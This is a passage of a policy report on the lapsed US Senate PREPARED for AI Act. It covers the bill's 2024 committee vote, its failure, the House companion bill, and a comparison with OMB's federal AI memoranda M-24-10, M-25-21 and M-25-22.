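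When the meeting resumed on July 31, the senators present adopted Peters's replacement text by unanimous consent and then approved the bill by 8 votes to 3, according to Kilbride (2024) in *Business Meeting on July 24 & 31, 2024*. Seven Democrats and Kyrsten Sinema, an independent, voted for it. Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, voted against it, as did James Lankford of Oklahoma and Rick Scott of Florida. The other four Republicans, Ron Johnson, Mitt Romney, Josh Hawley and Roger Marshall, sent proxy votes against it, which were recorded but did not count toward the result.

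The committee's press release on the vote called the bill "bipartisan". Its sponsors came from both parties, but Tillis, the Republican sponsor, did not sit on the committee, and all seven Republicans on it opposed the bill.

### What the Republicans objected to

The opponents' reasons are largely unknown. The committee published no minority views with its report. In an alert on JD Supra (2024), the law firm Akin described a "party-line vote". It wrote that Peters had discussed "substantive concerns" among his Republican colleagues and promised to work with them. Akin did not specify the concerns.

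The amendments also explain little. Paul had filed seven and Lankford two, but neither senator offered any at the meeting, so the committee never voted on them. Paul had filed amendments to most of the bills on the agenda, including nine to a bill on the federal permitting council, so his seven do not suggest a special interest in this bill.

On at least eight other bills that day, Paul cast the only vote against, while Lankford and Scott voted in favor and the four absent Republicans sent proxies in favor, so the party was not simply blocking everything Peters put forward. Republicans were not refusing all AI legislation either, since the Senate Commerce Committee approved eight AI bills on the same day, seven of them by voice vote. But most of those bills dealt with research, voluntary standards and education, and would have put fewer demands on agencies.

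In July 2023, Paul opposed an earlier bill on federal AI, the AI LEAD Act, which would have put a chief AI officer in each agency. He argued that it would give power to people who wanted to censor online speech, The Washington Times (2023) reported. The PREPARED for AI Act also required such officers. Paul may have had the same objection a year later, but his 2023 comments do not establish that.

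### How the bill ran out of time

Before the committee took up the bill, an aide said Peters would consider passing it alone or as part of a larger package, according to FedScoop. The annual defense authorization act was an obvious choice because it passes every year and often includes unrelated bills. Peters's Advancing American AI Act had become law that way in 2022. By August 2024, senators had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the new defense bill, and Akin counted 36 that concerned AI. Whether or not Peters tried this route again, the defense act that became law in December did not contain the PREPARED for AI Act.

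The committee did not send its report to the full Senate until December 16, four and a half months after the vote. The bill then went onto the Senate's calendar as number 697. The Senate took no further action, and the bill lapsed when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

The bill might have failed even if the committee had reported it earlier. The Senate passes most bills of this size by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Seven Republicans already opposed the bill, so it would probably have needed a full debate and 60 votes. Senate leaders rarely spend that much time on rules for agency management. After the November election, the opponents also had less reason to compromise, since their party was about to control the Senate and the White House.

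### The House bill

The House oversight committee reported its own bill on the subject on December 18, two days after the Senate committee reported the PREPARED for AI Act. The House bill was H.R. 7532, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024), and it had much broader support than the Senate bill. James Comer, the committee's Republican chairman, introduced it in March 2024 with Jamie Raskin, its senior Democrat. Three more members of each party joined them, ranging from the conservative Clay Higgins to the progressive Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

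The House bill relied more on public disclosure than on testing. An agency would have had to write an "AI governance charter" for every system that was high-risk or that used, produced or was trained on records about individuals. The charter would have had to name an official responsible for the system's outputs, with contact details, and identify the companies involved. It would also have had to describe the training data, list any audits and tests, and explain how the system affected the agency's decisions. The agency would have had to publish the charter before using the system, unless the system was exempt or OMB approved a waiver in advance.

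It also gave more protection to people affected by agency decisions. Agencies had to set up procedures for notifying them if AI had "substantively and meaningfully informed, augmented, or assisted" a decision, which is a lower threshold than being a principal basis for it. Where appropriate, people would also have had an opportunity for a review independent of the AI. A claimant whose examiner had glanced at an AI score before denying the claim might have qualified for both. The Senate bill provided for only some form of notice, and only for high-risk uses.

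The House bill was less specific about what an agency had to do before it bought or started using a system. It left OMB to define high risk and to set most of the rules on contracts. It put each agency's existing Chief Information Officer in charge, so agencies would not have needed a separate AI chief. Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, would have checked compliance every two years. OMB would have had an explicit duty to oversee compliance and could have used its existing enforcement powers.

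The Senate bill's tests and the House bill's charters could have complemented each other, but reconciling the bills would have taken weeks of negotiation, and Congress had about two weeks left, including the holidays. Both bills lapsed. The House bill had prominent sponsors from both parties, so its failure suggests that Republican opposition in the Senate committee was not the only obstacle.

To revive the PREPARED for AI Act, supporters would have had to reintroduce it and get it through the same Senate committee, which Paul has chaired since January 2025. Neither Peters nor Tillis ran for re-election in 2026, and both leave the Senate in January 2027.

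## What would the bill have added to OMB's own rules on AI?

The PREPARED for AI Act would have made permanent many of the duties that OMB had already imposed on agencies through M-24-10, which was still in force when the bill lapsed in January 2025. The bill would also have added some things that OMB could not or would not order, mainly outright bans, GAO reviews, changes to the FAR, and coverage of national security systems. But M-24-10 was stricter than the bill in some ways, and the bill would have saved only some of the protections that OMB dropped in 2025.

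### What M-24-10 required

M-24-10, which OMB issued in 2024 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applied its strictest rules to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Its definitions of these terms closely match the two parts of the bill's high-risk test. One difference is that M-24-10 also counted AI as safety-impacting when its output directly produced an action, not only when the output was a principal basis for a decision.

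An appendix listed purposes that OMB presumed to be in one of these categories. A Chief AI Officer could decide that a listed use did not qualify, but had to complete a documented risk assessment first and tell OMB within 30 days. The reported version of the bill had no such list, so each agency would have had to apply the test from scratch.

Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to follow nine minimum practices for AI in either category or stop using it. They had to assess the AI's likely impact and the quality of its data, test it in realistic conditions, and have someone outside the development team review the results. Once the AI was in use, they had to monitor it and repeat the real-world test at least once a year. The other practices included staff training, human oversight and public notice.

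Six more practices applied to rights-impacting AI. The benefits agency with the scoring software would have had to check whether the scores were much less accurate for some demographic groups, and correct disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. It would have had to notify claimants when the AI led to a denial and, where practicable, offer them a human review on appeal and a convenient way to opt out of the AI. The opt-out did not apply to AI used solely to deal with fraud, so the agency would have had a reason to say its software was only for that purpose.

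OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year for AI that could not feasibly comply in time. An agency with a full one-year extension never had to meet these requirements, because OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025.

### The bill and the memoranda compared

The replacement was OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025). The table compares both memoranda with the reported version of the bill.

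| Subject | Reported bill | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | High-risk | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Independent regulatory agencies | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| National security systems | No general exemption | Excluded | Excluded |
| Intelligence agencies | No general exemption | Exempt from the minimum practices | Exempt from the minimum practices |
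| Who grants waivers | Agency head or designated deputy | Chief AI Officer | Chief AI Officer |
| Length of a waiver | One year, then comply or stop | No fixed limit; yearly certification | No fixed limit; yearly certification |
| Risks that the agency cannot reduce enough | Agency "may decide to reevaluate" | Agency must stop using the AI | Agency must stop using the AI |
| Opting out of the AI | No right | Where practicable, if rights-impacting | Only in pilots, when possible |
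| Banned uses | Three | None | None |
| Main deadlines | 12 to 18 months after enactment | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

The bill's largest extension of existing policy was probably its coverage of national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. OMB left these systems to other policies, such as the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. Under the bill, an intelligence agency that bought AI to help choose surveillance targets would have needed the mandatory contract terms and the vendor's documents. It could have waived the real-world test on national security grounds, but after a year it would have had to run the test or switch the system off. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs did not discuss this in its report. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would probably have asked for an exemption if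 the bill had reached the Senate floor.

The bill would have limited waivers more strictly than OMB's rules did, but made them less public. Under OMB's memo M-24-10, a Chief AI Officer could waive any of the minimum practices, including monitoring, and keep the waiver in force by certifying each year that it was still valid. The bill allowed waivers only of the pre-deployment steps and required a more senior official to sign them. OMB told agencies to publish a summary of every waiver, with its justification, as far as law and policy allowed, while the bill required agencies to send waivers only to OMB and two congressional committees.

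The bill's rule on excessive risk was weaker than OMB's, but the two did not conflict, because an agency could have obeyed both by no longer using the AI. The weakness would have mattered much only if OMB had relaxed its own rule, which it did not do in 2025.

### Officers, boards and inventories

Most of the bill's administrative structure already existed. M-24-10 had given every agency 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer. It also required an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary, at each of the 24 major departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990. The bill would have required the same officers and boards, and both texts let agencies appoint an existing official who knew AI as the officer. The bill's main addition was a ban on developing or buying any AI, starting 120 days after enactment, for agencies that lacked an officer or a required board.

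A council of Chief AI Officers already existed. The bill would have made it permanent, given every agency's officer a seat and had GAO review its usefulness within three years. In M-25-21, OMB kept the council but guaranteed seats only to officers from the major agencies. The council will end in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

The Advancing American AI Act already required inventories of AI uses, and M-24-10 told agencies to mark the rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses from 2024 onward. Section 13 of the bill would have required several further details in the public version:

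- whether the agency built or bought the AI
- the risk level of each use, with a brief explanation
- the types of training data behind high-risk AI
- the date of each update and a log of the changes
- the number of classified or sensitive uses left out, with an unclassified summary of each

The last item would have been the most useful to outsiders. Neither memorandum requires the Defense Department to inventory its AI uses individually. M-24-10 required agencies to report yearly totals for uses left out of the inventories, including how many affected rights or safety, but M-25-21 does not. The bill would have repealed section 7225(d) of the Advancing American AI Act, one of two provisions that OMB cites for exempting the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies when it asks for plans on AI use. The drafters apparently wanted the Defense Department to keep an inventory too.

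### What was new

Neither memorandum bans any use of AI outright, so the bill's three bans would have been new. OMB could have imposed similar bans itself, but they would have been less durable.

Other additions required legislation. GAO would have had to report on risk classification every year for five years and decide whether agencies' disclosure of AI uses belonged on its High Risk List, which identifies government programs with serious weaknesses. Congressional committees could have requested a classified annex and the sensitive entries in an inventory. The two purchasing pilots also needed new legal authority.

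The bill would also have changed the rules for vendors. In M-24-10, OMB only recommended contract terms on matters such as data rights and documentation. For AI already in use, it suggested that agencies ask vendors to make changes "voluntarily", since existing contracts might not require them. The bill would have made such terms mandatory in new purchases of high-risk AI and ordered the FAR Council to update the government-wide purchasing rules. It would also have given agencies and vendors a shared procedure for reporting adverse outcomes, which M-24-10 had left mostly to each agency's monitoring.

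The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* reports that the growing body of AI guidance, added on top of the FAR, can be difficult for agencies and vendors to navigate. It is particularly hard to know at what stage of a purchase to assess risk. The bill could have helped by requiring the FAR Council to address the results of risk evaluations in the FAR itself, which contracting officers already use.

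### The introduced version's links to executive policy

The bill Peters filed depended more on the Biden administration's policies. Section 6 required agencies to follow the AI principles in Trump's Executive Order 13960 and Biden's Executive Order 14110. If Congress had passed that text, it would have been unclear whether Biden's principles still bound agencies after Trump revoked Biden's order. The committee removed the requirement in July 2024, six months before the revocation.

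The Senate bill as introduced also included a clause that overrode conflicting OMB guidance, but only the guidance on AI contracts that the Advancing American AI Act required. The clause did not mention M-24-10, and OMB had not yet issued M-24-18, its September 2024 memorandum on buying AI. The committee dropped the clause too, probably with little effect, because a statute overrides a conflicting memorandum anyway.

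### What OMB changed in 2025

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of American "global AI dominance", according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). M-24-10 stayed in force until OMB replaced it on April 3. The White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer in its announcement of the new policies. He blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes.

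Despite the change in tone, M-25-21 kept much of the earlier system. Agencies still need a Chief AI Officer, inventories, tests before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and staff training. People affected by AI-enabled decisions must still have access to a human review and an appeal "when appropriate". Agencies must safely stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. OMB also added a requirement that a named official accept the risk of each high-impact use in writing.

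The new "high-impact" category replaced the two older ones. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes it as simpler and more narrowly focused on systems with significant consequences. The definition is only a little narrower, as it no longer mentions the environment. Merging the categories had a larger effect because it removed the extra practices for rights-impacting AI. All high-impact AI now has the same seven minimum practices, whereas rights-impacting AI had 15. The real reduction is smaller, since OMB folded some of the old practices into others.

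Still, people affected by AI lost protections. Agencies no longer have to notify someone when AI leads to a denial of benefits. They must offer an opt-out only in pilots, and only when possible. They also no longer have to test for significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Their impact assessments must instead describe any data on legally protected groups, where applicable, and any plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination. OMB replaced the duty to consult affected communities with an option for users and the public to submit feedback, "where appropriate".

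Agencies also gained flexibility. A limited pilot is exempt as long as the Chief AI Officer certifies it and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable and lets people opt in or out when possible. M-25-21 lists 15 kinds of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including decisions on federal benefits and translation that directly informs an agency decision. But an official below the Chief AI Officer can now determine that a listed use is not high-impact, as long as the official documents the decision and notifies the Chief AI Officer.

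Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they followed the new practices. OMB can check this through its own reviews, the annual inventories or direct requests. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and of their decisions that listed uses are not high-impact, so outsiders can see some of the exceptions. Outsiders have much less information for checking an agency's report that it complies. The bill's annual GAO reports would have helped with this, because GAO could have looked at the underlying records.

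### The new rules on contracts

OMB also replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts when an agency later uses an option to renew or extend them. The bill had no explicit rule for renewals. M-25-22 also directs agencies to buy American AI where the law allows, a preference the bill did not contain. *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), an entry that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added to its policy catalog in July 2026, highlights that provision.

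M-25-22's rules on training data are clearer than the bill's and apply more widely. The bill did not make clear whether an agency could let a vendor train commercial products on government data. OMB tells agencies to ensure that contracts permanently prohibit training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data, or on the system's outputs, without the agency's explicit consent. This requirement covers AI purchases generally, while the bill's data terms covered only high-risk ones.

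A footnote in M-25-22 defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision. It cites M-25-21, which instead says "a principal basis". The difference could matter because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. If an examiner relied equally on an AI system's score and a medical report, a contracting officer who read only M-25-22 might conclude that the use was not high-impact. OMB probably did not intend this, and M-25-21 should govern because M-25-22 refers to it for the definition.

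### Was a memorandum enough?

The best argument for a statute is that M-24-10's minimum practices were mandatory for only four months before OMB replaced them. Agencies then had another year to document compliance with the new ones. A vendor or an agency has little reason to invest in a testing program that may be optional by the time it is ready. M-24-10 and its replacement also both state that they create no rights for the public, so a claimant would have had a hard time using them in court.

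But the bill would have prevented only some of what happened in 2025. It would have required agencies to write rules on plain-language notice, so claimants would probably still have received some notice about AI. Agencies could not lawfully have used the pilot exemption for high-risk uses without first obtaining a waiver of the steps they wanted to skip. The reported version, however, contained no right to opt out and no specific test for differences between demographic groups, so it would not have preserved those protections through a change of administration.

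The bill would also have taken longer to apply than OMB's rules. If it had become law on January 1, 2025, its pre-deployment duties for new high-risk AI would have begun 19 months after the deadline in M-24-10 and three months after the one in M-25-21. Agencies would have had OMB's rules in the meantime, but the statute would have protected few people in its first year.

Congress had already required OMB to issue guidance through the AI in Government Act of 2020, so the new administration could rewrite M-24-10 but could not leave agencies without a memorandum. The Chief AI Officers and governance boards survived even though M-24-10 had based them on Biden's revoked order. The Trump administration evidently found them useful for promoting AI as well as controlling it.

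Opponents of a statute can reasonably argue that AI changes too fast for Congress to write detailed rules. In 2022, for example, the Advancing American AI Act excluded common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, from its definition of an AI system. By 2025, some people were buying word processors mainly for their AI features, so OMB had to explain in M-25-22 that such a product would probably be covered, while an ordinary word processor that suggests text would not. OMB could do this in a few sentences, but Congress would have needed another bill.

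This objection applies less to the bill's central test. OMB kept the phrase "a principal basis" when it moved from M-24-10 to M-25-21, under two administrations with very different views of AI, so putting it into law would not have locked in a category that OMB was about to drop. The bill also left the templates and much of the guidance to OMB, which would have had to review the guidance at least every two years. It was riskier to put the detailed parts into law, such as the three bans and the list of vendor documents, because agencies could not have waived them and OMB could not have corrected them.
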